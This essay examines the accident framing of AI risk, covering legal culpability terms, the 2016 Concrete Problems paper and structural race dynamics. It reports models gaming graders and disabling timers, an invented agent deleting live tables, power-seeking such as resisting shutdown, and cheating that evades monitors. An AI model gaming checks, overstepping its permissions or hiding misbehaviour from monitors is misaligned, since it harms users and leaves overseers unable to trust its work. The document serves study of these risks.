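# The accident framing of AI risk and its critics

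## What accident, misuse, structure and recklessness mean

The accident framing of AI risk presents harm from misaligned AI (AI that pursues something other than what its designers or users want) as an accident. People who use the framing usually contrast accidents with misuse, in which someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Machine-learning researchers have had a working definition of "accident" since 2016. By 2019, dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse had become the prevailing approach in the field, as the governance researchers Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Critics respond that the word "accident" obscures who took the risk and the pressures that led them to take it. Both sides rely on a few terms that are used loosely in everyday English, and an invented case illustrates most of them.

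A retailer asks an AI agent to convert its customer records to a new format before the shop opens at eight. The records are in a database that the warehouse also uses. At ten to eight the conversion is stuck because the warehouse's software keeps locking some of the tables. The agent has permission to delete and rebuild tables, so it deletes the locked ones, creates new ones in the right format and reports that the job is done. The deleted tables held every order the warehouse had yet to ship, and the last backup is a month old.

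This was an accident in one plain sense, because nobody at the retailer or the company that built the agent wanted it to happen. But most people would want to know more than the story tells them before they settled on that word. A colleague might have told the manager a week earlier that the agent deletes things when it runs short of time. Or the agent's working notes, the text that such systems often write as they plan, might contain a line about unshipped orders. Either fact would make "accident" seem slightly wrong, though for different reasons.

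### Agents, objectives and misalignment

An AI agent is a program that takes a job, then chooses and carries out the steps itself, such as running commands or editing files. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes the core of agency as planning, which means using a model of the world to choose actions that lead to the outcomes the system pursues. He stresses planning because people readily say that a microwave is "trying" to warm their food, but hardly anyone would say that it is planning to. He counts a system as a planner if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well enough, whatever is going on inside. Talk of what an agent "aims at" or "foresees" can rest on the same standard, without any claim about consciousness.

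Developers train an agent by choosing a quantity, called the objective function, and running an algorithm that adjusts the system's internal settings to raise or lower it. Suppose the builders of the database agent trained it on practice jobs, with 1 point for each job that passed an automatic format check and a deduction of 0.01 for every minute taken. An agent that runs into a locked table, asks a human and waits twenty minutes scores 0.80. An agent that deletes the table and finishes in two minutes scores 0.98. If the practice databases never held anything that mattered to anyone else, the score does not distinguish a harmless deletion from a ruinous one, and training favours deleting the table even if nobody intended it.

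A trained system can end up pursuing something other than the quantity its developers chose, and Carlsmith does not assume that an agent contains an explicit objective function. An agent's objective, meaning what its plans tend towards, is therefore distinct from the objective function used in training.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its designers or users want, which makes it different from incompetence. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that loses money trading shares because it misjudged a price. Its designers did not intend the loss, but the system was pursuing what they wanted it to pursue, so its behaviour was not misaligned. He compares misaligned behaviour to a heat-seeking missile that pursues the wrong target, and contrasts it with a nuclear plant melting down. In the database case, an agent that mistook the locked tables for empty copies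 made a factual error, while one that registered the orders but gave them no weight had faulty objectives. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to draw this distinction, and doubts that it will always be a deep one.

### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways its designers did not intend. The standard example, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe use, is a self-driving car that crashes because it misreads its surroundings.

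Misuse risk is the risk that people will deliberately use AI to do harm. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) explicitly exclude accidents and incompetent use, because neither involves an intention to harm. They also concede that "misuse" is a contentious and political concept, because people disagree about what counts as harmful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse a little more broadly, as unethical use in general, with malicious use as the clearest case. The narrower definition is more useful here, because a careless manager might count as a misuser under the broader one.

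Structural risk arises from the incentives and environment in which AI is built and used, and from how AI changes them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest testing for it by asking whether changing the behaviour of any one person involved would remove the danger. Suppose every retailer in the district lets its agents delete tables without approval, because shops that wait for a human to sign off open late and lose customers. Sacking one hasty manager would do little, because her replacement would face the same rivals and the same eight o'clock deadline.

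The definitions of accident and misuse depend on what somebody intended, while the definition of structure depends on what would have happened had somebody acted differently. A single event can therefore be an accident with structural causes, and the lost orders could easily be an example.

### The legal ladder of fault

Criminal lawyers have had to find finer distinctions than "on purpose" and "by accident". The best-known American set comes from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962. Its drafters wanted legislatures to replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms (Open Casebook, *MPC culpability definitions*). Many did so, at least in part. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five states whose provisions on fault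 show the Code's influence.

Purpose is the most culpable mental state. A person causes a harm purposely when causing it is his conscious object. In *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a driver who steers straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him. Knowledge is the next level down, where the person is aware that the harm is practically certain to follow, whether or not he wants it. Kagan's example is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going, though he would have preferred a clear road. The pedestrian's injury is a foreseen side effect, a result that the driver expects from his action but does not aim at.

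A person is reckless when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in *Borden*, described someone who drives at 80 miles per hour through a neighbourhood, runs over a child and paralyses her. The driver neither wanted to hit her nor thought it practically certain that he would, but he knew the danger and drove on. A person is negligent when he fails to notice the same sort of risk, a reasonable person would have noticed it, and the failure is gross. A driver might be negligent if he reversed fast out of a driveway next to a school at home time and it never occurred to him that children might be behind the car.

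Under these definitions, taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable. Surgeons and ambulance drivers run substantial risks for good reasons, and under the Code, the nature and purpose of a person's conduct matter. But a good purpose is not always enough to excuse the risk. Kagan mentions a police officer whom a Texas court convicted of reckless assault after he sped to a crime scene without his siren on and hit another patrol car.

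A person who is not even negligent is not at fault and normally commits no crime, as when a careful driver's well-kept tyre bursts and the car strikes a cyclist. Section 2.05 of the *Model Penal Code* makes an exception for minor offences, which it terms violations, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose liability regardless of fault. A driver may still be fined for speeding, for example, even if he didn't know his speedometer had failed. In New Hampshire's criminal code, the General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* similarly requires one of the four mental states for a felony or misdemeanour conviction but not for a violation.

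Two details of the Code matter for AI. Proof of a more culpable state of mind also satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so purpose or knowledge is enough wherever recklessness is. A person also counts as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless he actually believes it is false. An engineer who strongly suspects that the backups have stopped running and deliberately avoids checking is therefore treated as knowing that they have stopped.

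Lawyers disagree about how close recklessness is to intention. In *Borden* the Supreme Court considered whether a reckless assault involves force "against" another person under a sentencing law. Five justices decided that it does not. Kagan, writing for four of them, reasoned that reckless conduct is not aimed at anyone. The four dissenters replied that a reckless person has deliberately decided to endanger someone else. Kagan also wrote of people convicted of reckless crimes for "accidents" caused by texting or drinking at the wheel, so in her usage, at least, an event can be both an accident and a crime.

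### Great harm without power-seeking

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, influence or protection from shutdown because they help with almost any goal. For example, an agent trying to prove theorems and an agent trying to sell shoes both have reason to acquire more computing time. According to Carlsmith, an AI system might seek power by breaking out of a contained environment, making backup copies of itself, misleading people about its goals, or resisting attempts to switch it off.

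The database agent did none of this. It used permissions it already had, and it would have stopped if the manager had come in at 7:51 and pressed the stop button. Carlsmith gives a similar case on a larger scale. Designers want an AI system to send electricity to two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. People in the other town could be seriously harmed, even though the system has not tried to gain or keep power.

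A reckless misaligned agent pursues its task in disregard of serious harm it could foresee, without trying to cause the harm or gain power. "Could foresee" is looser than the legal test, which requires the person to be aware of the risk. The looser wording is deliberate, because it is often hard to tell whether information an agent had access to affected its plan.

Carlsmith thinks harm from systems that do not seek power is much easier to limit. Such a system can do only as much damage as its existing power allows, and it will not resist people who try to stop it, so he finds it hard to see why they would fail to contain the problem before it threatened humanity as a whole. This is a strong argument about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but it is less reassuring about smaller harms. An agent running a payments network already has enough access to do a lot of damage. An agent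 that is willing to be switched off can also complete a harmful deletion in two seconds, before anyone can intervene.

The distinction can be hard to draw in practice. Suppose the agent had lacked permission to delete the tables, but had found an administrator's password in an old file and used it. Its only aim would have been to finish the job on time, yet Carlsmith lists gaining unauthorised capabilities as an example of power-seeking.

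### What the people knew and what the system foresaw

Of the two facts missing from the database story, the colleague's warning bears on what the humans intended or knew, and the line in the agent's notes bears on what the AI system aimed at or foresaw. People arguing about whether an AI failure was an accident often mix up these two questions, and varying the story helps keep them separate.

| Version of the story | The people at the retailer | The agent |
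|---|---|---|
| An employee with a grudge tells the agent to wipe the orders | Purpose | Aims at the deletion, as instructed |
| Staff test the agent with care; it takes the live tables for empty copies | No fault | Does not foresee the loss |
| The manager shrugs off a warning about exactly that mix-up | Recklessness | Does not foresee the loss |
| Staff test the agent with care; its notes mention the orders and it deletes them anyway | No fault | Foresees the loss as a side effect |
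| The manager shrugs off a warning that it will sacrifice other people's data; its notes mention the orders and it deletes them anyway | Recklessness | Foresees the loss as a side effect |

The middle column is a simplification, because the manager, the engineers who built the agent and the firm that sold it may all have different levels of culpability. The firm can have its own level because the Code's definition of a "person" includes corporations where relevant. The definition does not mention software, so calling an agent reckless is an analogy, which holds only to the extent that the agent factored the risk into its plans.

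Some researchers build the question about the system into their categories. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reserve "misalignment" for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and class harm that the system causes without realising it as "mistakes". They separate the two because the remedies differ. Testing and staged release do much to prevent mistakes, whereas a system that knowingly works against its developer calls for the kind of monitoring and access control a company would use on an untrusted insider. They say they use "know" very broadly, so that it covers even a learned, "instinctive" bias. Their scheme classes the second and third rows of the table as mistakes and the last two as misalignment, regardless of the manager's warning.

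If "accident" means only that the designers did not intend the harm, all four of those rows are accidents. But intending a result is different from foreseeing it. The designers of AlphaGo intended the program to play the board game Go well, and did not foresee its individual moves. Carlsmith also considers the reverse, in which a designer thinks a system is likely to seek power in ways the designer does not want, and deploys it anyway. He calls this "unintended", which he distinguishes from "unforeseen", and grants that the choice is not especially principled. In the Code's terms, a designer who does this without good justification is reckless about the harm that follows, and one who was practically certain of the harm has caused it knowingly. The term "unintended" applies to both of these designers and also to the driver whose tyre burst.

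## The technical case for treating AI risk as accidents

The researchers who brought the accident framing into machine learning in 2016 wanted to identify technical problems that people could start working on, and had little interest in assigning fault. They started from the claim, which is hard to dispute, that a well-meaning team can build a system that does harm even when nobody attacks or abuses it. They added that the causes recur across very different systems, so engineers can study them in general instead of treating each accident as a one-off.

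### Karnofsky's three kinds of risk

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, was about to make AI one of its main priorities. He divided the dangers into misuse, accidents and "other risks". He was writing about AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. He put the chance of such AI arriving within twenty years at 10% or more, and did not think the dangers applied to the systems of 2016.

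He used "misuse" to mean authoritarians, terrorists or other power-seeking people getting hold of an enormously powerful technology. Accidents would come from systems that pursued their assigned goals in increasingly effective and unexpected ways. Programmers might specify a different goal from the one they intended, or a system might fail to detect that its surroundings had changed. His main example was a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. When such a system plays an Atari game, the reward is the score. A far more capable one, working outside a game, could set its own reward sensor to the maximum and then stop anyone from switching it off. It might pass every test beforehand, because doing this takes more skill and more access to the world than the tests allow.

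The "other risks" came from the widespread use of AI rather than from a particular accident or misuse. Karnofsky's example was automation that worsened inequality and people's job prospects. He gave this group less weight because he expected such harms to be less extreme and to develop gradually, which would leave time to respond, and because he thought they were somewhat less neglected. This judgement was tentative, and it suited a funder looking for neglected catastrophes. He discussed competitive pressure under accidents, noting that institutions "racing" to deploy powerful AI might take too few precautions.

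Karnofsky cared most about two categories of AI risk, accidents and misuse. Accidents offered scientists more to do, because they posed technical problems that researchers could start on immediately. Misuse called for strategy and policy analysis, and he worried that paying people to discuss it would reward them for attracting attention and lead to premature regulation. His rough impression was that the probability of a catastrophic accident was not high, since people would try to prevent one, but that the stakes might still make the risk very important. He also thought the technical work would be informative whatever it found, since attention could shift to misuse if accidents turned out to be easy to prevent.

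### How *Concrete Problems* defined and sorted accidents

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of such problems for machine-learning researchers, with proposed experiments for each. Within days, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper, in a short post of the same title, to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable the risks were. He disclosed that four of the six researchers were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy.

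Amodei and colleagues define accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Later they describe an accident as a situation in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it produced "harmful and unexpected results". They include carelessness about the learning process among the causes, so an accident in either sense can easily be somebody's fault. The two definitions differ for a designer like Carlsmith's, who expects unwanted behaviour and deploys the system anyway. That behaviour meets the first definition because it is unintended, but not the second, because the designer expected it.

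"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. It illustrates each of its five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| What went wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer specified the wrong objective function | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that way is quicker |
| The designer specified the wrong objective function | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
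| The designer can judge results correctly, but only at a cost that rules out doing it often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| The objective was right, but the system learned badly | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The objective was right, but the system learned badly | Robustness to distributional shift | Use its office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

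This arrangement helps with diagnosis. If the objective function is wrong, a system with unlimited data and perfect learning will still do harm, and may do more because it is better at maximising the wrong thing. Better data and learning would, however, help a great deal with the problems in the last two rows.

### The vase and the impact penalty

As an invented example of how a side effect arises, suppose a robot earns 1 for moving a box across a room and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. The direct route takes five steps and goes through a vase, while the route around the vase takes eight.

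- Through the vase: 1 − (5 × 0.01) = 0.95
- Around the vase: 1 − (8 × 0.01) = 0.92

A robot that maximises this reward breaks the vase to gain 0.03. It would do so whether the vase was worth ten pounds or ten thousand, because the reward depends only on the box and the steps. Amodei and colleagues say such an objective implicitly expresses indifference to everything it leaves out. An agent may therefore cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task.

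A penalty of 0.05 for breaking the vase lowers the reward for the direct route to 0.90, so the robot goes around. But the robot will still break the vase if avoiding it would lose more than 0.05 in reward. If the detour took eleven steps, for example, it would earn only 0.89, and the robot would take the direct route.

Designers who think of the vase in advance can add a penalty for it. They are unlikely to think of everything else the robot might disturb, such as the walls or an electrical socket it could short out. The authors therefore considered penalising change in general, so that the robot would prefer ways of doing its job that left the rest of the room alone. The simplest version measures the distance between the present state of the environment, s_i, and its starting state, s_0, and subtracts an amount proportional to that distance from the reward:

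reward = task reward − λ × d(s_i, s_0)

Here d is the distance and λ sets how heavily change counts. But the environment also changes for reasons unrelated to the robot. Suppose each object out of place lowers the reward by 0.05, and a colleague moves a mug from the cupboard to a desk. The robot now gets more reward by putting the mug back, if that takes fewer than five steps. An agent trained this way would resist every change, including those the people around it were trying to make.

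A better version compares the future that follows from the agent's current policy (its rule for choosing actions) with the one that would have followed had it behaved passively, for instance by standing still. This version penalizes the robot for the vase, which breaks only if the robot walks into it, but not for the mug, which the colleague would have taken out in either case.

"Passive" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may drop it, so inaction is not always passive. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests replacing inaction with a policy that engineers know to be safe, even if it is inefficient, and improving on it from there. Distance between states is also hard to measure, because whether a spinning fan counts as a change depends on how the room is described.

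"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses discouraging an agent from getting into positions where it could easily do damage, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One existing measure of influence, empowerment, captures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, but a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only a single bit, because the agent can only press it or not. Penalising empowerment could even lead a robot to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

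None of these proposals was ready for use, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that good solutions would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about how each system might fail. The paper argues for pursuing them because side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a method that works for one might work for the other.

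### Gaming the score and checking the work

A robot hacks its reward when it scores well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. A cleaning robot might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, or make new messes to earn more by cleaning them up. Both strategies are valid within the formal problem that its designers set.

Amodei and colleagues anticipated the objection that bad objective functions merely show individual designers' incompetence. They answered that the same causes keep appearing. A robot perceives an office only through imperfect sensors, so its designers often have to reward it for what it sees rather than for the actual state of the room. A measure can also stop tracking the task once a system optimises it hard, which economists call Goodhart's law. A cleaning robot that uses more bleach may ordinarily be cleaning more, but if its reward depends on bleach use,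 it can pour the bottle down the drain. The reward also has to be computed in physical hardware, so a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with the sensor or the circuit.

The paper's best argument for studying such failures is probably that their causes recur. Recurring causes justify shared methods, much as recurring metal fatigue justifies a theory of it. If every bad objective were an isolated blunder, the remedy would be to hire better engineers. The argument does not excuse anyone, since an engineer who ignores a well-known cause of failure has less excuse than one who encounters it for the first time.

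Scalable oversight concerns tasks where people could recognise good work but cannot check it often enough. The ideal test of a cleaning robot might be how happy its user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for each of thousands of training runs, so designers use quicker tests, such as whether any dirt is visible. Training on those tests rewards a robot for hiding dirt as well as for removing it.

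The paper's main remedy is a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent receives its true reward on only a small share of occasions, say 10%, but the designers judge it on all of them. The agent has to learn which easily observed signals predict the true reward and when they stop doing so. Sweeping dirt under the rug would break the link between the user's reaction and the true reward, so such an agent should avoid it, according to the paper.

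### Harm during learning and after deployment

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. The worst outcome in a video game is a lost life, but a real robot helicopter can crash. Engineers can guard against that by programming a manoeuvre that takes over whenever the helicopter flies too low. This works when there are few ways to fail and the engineers know them all. Amodei and colleagues doubted that this would be true for an agent running a power grid. They suggested doing more of the exploration in simulation, or restricting it to situations from which the agent could recover, such as when a quadcopter is high enough to correct a mistake before it hits the ground.

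Distributional shift occurs when a system is used in situations that differ from those it was trained on. Suppose that 90% of a robot's training rooms were offices and 10% were workshops, and that it makes mistakes in 1% of offices and 20% of workshops. Its error rate in training is 2.9%. If its buyers use it equally in offices and workshops, the rate rises to 10.5%, although the robot has not changed.

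A developer who knows both distributions can correct for this by weighting each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), where x is the situation. Workshops get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and offices get 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Applying these weights to the training results gives the right answer of 10.5%. The method fails if the two distributions are far apart, and if the training data contained no workshops, there are no workshop examples to weight.

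It also assumes that the right response y to a given situation x is the same in both settings, or p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x). This assumption is false if two floors look identical to the robot but only one can withstand a harsh solvent. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" identifies a particular concern: developers cannot test the assumption because they have little or no labelled data from deployment, so a system that depends on it could fail without warning.

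"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that a system used in conditions unlike its training should perform well most of the time and recognise when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. A robot that can't recognise this might encounter an office pet for the first time and try to wash it with soap.

### Why the authors left superintelligence out

Before 2016, much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. Amodei and colleagues thought a productive discussion did not need such scenarios, which could make it speculative and imprecise, as some critics had already complained. A researcher who does not believe in superintelligence can still measure how many vases a robot breaks in a simulated room.

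"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicts that its five problems will matter more as systems become more capable, and it points to three trends that could make them worse: the growing use of reinforcement learning, more complex environments, and more autonomy. It describes small accidents as a very concrete threat, both because of the harm itself and because people would justifiably lose trust in automated systems. It considers the risk of larger accidents harder to gauge, but expresses hope for an approach to safety that will remain relevant as systems grow more powerful.

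"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has a section on related efforts that lists other problems separately, including abuse, fairness, policy, privacy, security and transparency. The paper calls this research urgent and says that it overlaps with work on accidents. Dividing the work makes sense, since an expert on reward functions may know nothing about discrimination law. But the paper also notes that public discussions often used "AI safety" to mean reducing accident risk, and under that usage fairness and policy are related to safety but not part of it. None of the paper's five accident problems covers the decision to deploy a system that still has one of them. Two later critics, Raji and Dobbe, re-examined the list against real crashes.

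Researchers kept using the framing after language models replaced robots as the usual example. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) warned that greater autonomy increases the potential for accidents caused by badly specified or misinterpreted instructions. It listed misuse alongside accidents and proposed an approach to alignment that also considers the responsibilities of users, developers and society.

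### The five problems in current models

Side effects are now easy to measure, because coding agents work with files and commands that a program can inspect afterwards. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 150 harmless-looking coding tasks, each with one hidden test for success and another for a specific kind of damage. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of a second file to a first and can be run again without adding them twice. An agent achieved this by emptying the second file, which, like the vase in the earlier example, it had never been asked to touch.

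Current agents completed 95% of the tasks on average but only 37% without causing the specified damage. These figures don't measure how often agents cause damage in ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues selected tasks that were likely to produce it. They had an AI system rewrite each task, up to five times, until a weaker agent both succeeded and did damage, and they kept the 150 highest-rated results out of 1,046. The results still matter because stronger agents also caused damage on tasks designed around weaker agents' failures, so greater skill at the task had not eliminated the side effects.

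*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a more moderate figure from ordinary office work. Eleven models each attempted 201 tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Each task had a list of the changes the user authorised, and any other change counted as a breach. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests and 8.4% for the other tasks. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there were two with that subject, and many models picked one, although their instructions told them to ask. The test measures breaches of permission, not harm, so guessing the right email still counts as a breach. Rates ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across models that were about equally good at the tasks, so developers evidently have some control over the problem.

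AI models have become more inventive at reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how models behaved when METR, an organisation that tests them, gave them programming and research tasks. When asked to write fast code, OpenAI's o3 wrote a program that found the answer the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that timed the run. Across one large set of tasks o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs, but on one task from another set it cheated every time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on evaluating language models, cautions that such rates are specific to the task and the software around the model, and are not a general rate of cheating.

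*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave thirteen models tasks that could all be solved honestly and recorded how often they took shortcuts anyway. The rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% of runs. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which shares its initial training but then went through much heavier reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The two models also differ in other parts of their later training, so the comparison does not prove that reinforcement learning was responsible, but it fits what one would have predicted from the 2016 paper.

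The advice to engineer systems carefully has held up fairly well. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 found a folder of answers meant for the grader and copied them. When he removed the folder, it solved the problem honestly. Changes like this cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or nearly nine-tenths, without reducing the models' success at the tasks.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites studies that point in both directions. Rogero wrote the review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit long concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. He is more confident that the cheating has become more sophisticated. In an audit by the software company Cursor, an AI reviewer judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution for 63% of the problems it solved on a popular coding benchmark.

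Scalable oversight has grown harder for the reason the 2016 paper gave. Rogero reports that reward hacking becomes more common as coding agents outpace the tools that check their work, and suggests that verifying code may become a bigger bottleneck than writing it. METR's staff already had to be familiar with a task and read the code carefully to tell some clever optimisations from cheating. They warned that they might one day lose confidence in their manual reviews.

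The two learning problems now take different forms. A language model in training is unlikely to put a mop in a socket, but it can damage the computers it trains on, and Rogero mentions OpenAI models that exploited the company's internal software for over two months. For distributional shift, he cites an older study of a system that learned to identify pneumonia from chest X-rays. It had partly learned to recognise hospitals with many pneumonia patients, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Thaman's results may include a newer form of the same problem. Some models that almost never cheated on his standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, as if the good behaviour they had learned did not extend to more difficult tasks.

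### What the framing did not foresee

The cleaning robot that shuts its eyes does not know that anyone would object. Early real cases were similar. In a well-known case, a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled collecting bonuses and never finished the race. METR points out that this program had no general knowledge of what people intended by a race, so it could not have known that it was cheating. The natural remedy was to convey the designer's intention better.

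Current models often have that knowledge already. After o3 proposed its trick with the timer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably judged its exploits acceptable. METR also tried adding instructions to a task where o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% when o3 was told not to cheat, and 95% when it was told to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. METR ran each instruction twenty times, so the differences between them mean little, but none came close to solving the problem. METR acknowledges that a model might treat such tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome.

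"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is right about the mechanism, since training reinforces whatever scores well. But none of its examples involves a system that can explain why its behaviour is wrong and then carries on. Google DeepMind's scheme would class a harmful version of o3's trick as misalignment rather than a mistake because the system acted knowingly, a distinction the word "accident" doesn't capture.

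A second surprise was that learning to hack one reward can change how a model behaves elsewhere. The 2016 paper presents a hack as a flaw in how an agent relates to one particular reward. Thaman summarises later experiments in which training a model on small, low-stakes hacks led it to find new ones, and sometimes to do harm in unrelated ways. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks in training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Rogero notes that ordinary training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

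The remedy that worked better was for developers to tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, which would have looked perverse in 2016. The model may still cheat, but it is then following instructions, and the cheating is less likely to spread into other kinds of misbehaviour. Nobody understands very well why this works, and it has known gaps. But if the same exploit has different consequences depending on what the model was told about it, a correct account of the accident has to include more than the objective function.

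Researchers had partly anticipated that AI systems would conceal misbehaviour. Amodei and colleagues proposed "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would reveal an agent willing to exploit them, but warned that a capable agent might recognise the trap and misbehave less obviously elsewhere. METR similarly warned that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. There was already some experimental evidence of this when METR gave its warning.

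All this has also made one of the paper's two definitions harder to apply. In 2016 an engineer might not have expected a program to tamper with its own score. A developer who releases a coding agent today has years of published examples to consult, often including tests of its own earlier models. If the agent cheats and harms someone, the developer can still call the result unintended, but it will struggle to call it unexpected.

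## The structural critique: incentives as causes of harm

If a rival is about to release a coding agent, for example, a developer may release its own without first fixing a known habit of cheating. Calling any resulting harm an "accident" or "misuse" doesn't account for this competitive pressure. In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that discussions of AI risk regularly left out such pressures, and that policymakers therefore looked for remedies in too few places. They wanted analysts to keep the accident and misuse perspectives and add a "structural perspective."

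### The last link in the chain

Their argument begins with how people explain a harm. Someone thinking about misuse looks for the person who abused the technology, and someone thinking about accidents looks for the system that misbehaved. Both tend to stop at the last step before the harm, so they propose remedies aimed at that step: ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. The chain of causes is often much longer, and it may be possible to intervene earlier in it.

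Explaining a harm as misuse also assumes that it would have been prevented if one malicious person had had different motives or no access to the technology. Explaining it as an accident assumes that a more patient, competent or cautious engineer would have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reply that in many situations the risk stays about the same whatever any one actor does, as with the competing retailers and their hasty agents. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving, because if one skier had stayed at home, the next might have triggered the same slide.

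An invented race between AI developers puts numbers on this. Suppose five evenly matched developers want to launch a powerful system, only the first launch matters, and any hasty launch carries a 10% risk of disaster. One of them decides to test its system properly, which cuts the risk from its own launch to 2%. But testing takes time, so it now launches first only 5% of the time instead of 20%. The total risk is:

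(0.05 × 2%) + (0.95 × 10%) = 9.6%

One developer's switch to proper testing has lowered the risk by less than half a percentage point. If all five developers tested properly, the risk would be 2%.

If the careful developer had tested only a little, so that its own launch carried an 8% risk, and had kept its one-in-five chance of launching first, the total risk would have been (0.2 × 8%) + (0.8 × 10%), which is also 9.6%. A developer that cared only about safety could therefore decide that being fast and slightly safer than its rivals does as much good as being slow and careful, while letting it launch first four times as often.

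Keeping all five careful is also hard. If one of them skips the tests and so launches first 80% of the time, the risk rises from 2% to 8.4%. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that for collective norms to work, the parties need to define the problem in roughly the same way, agree where to draw the lines, and have the technical means to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations. Even then, they say, success is not guaranteed.

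All of this depends on the numbers. If one developer were so far ahead that it would still launch first 90% of the time after testing properly, its decision to test properly would be enough to bring the risk down to 2.8%, and it would make sense for a policymaker to concentrate on that developer. Competition also doesn't always reward haste. Parents pay extra for a safer car seat because the danger falls on their own child, and manufacturers compete to sell them one. Competition rewards haste when buyers cannot judge safety, or when much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. Whether one agent's behaviour matters therefore has to be determined for each situation, not for AI as a whole.

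### How AI and its surroundings affect each other

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish two directions of influence. AI can change the environment in which people make decisions, and that environment can change how people build and use AI.

Their historical example of the first direction is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, European armies depended on railways with interlocking timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Even a government that wanted only to defend itself had to decide early, while unsure what its neighbours were doing. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, yet on this account they helped cause and widen the war.

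The essay acknowledges that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered. The debate doesn't affect the logical point, which requires only that a technology could do harm in this way. But a disputed case is poor evidence that such effects are common or large, and the essay examines no other historical catastrophe in any detail.

Its main AI example, nuclear deterrence, is similar. Deterrence depends on each state having enough weapons survive an attack to strike back. AI might help a rival track missiles and submarines that were previously safe. A state that feared losing them would be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives were defensive. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, even if no AI weapons were used in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. They also describe less dramatic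 possibilities, such as monopolies that form because AI favours large companies, or a loss of privacy because AI makes personal data cheaper to collect and easier to sell.

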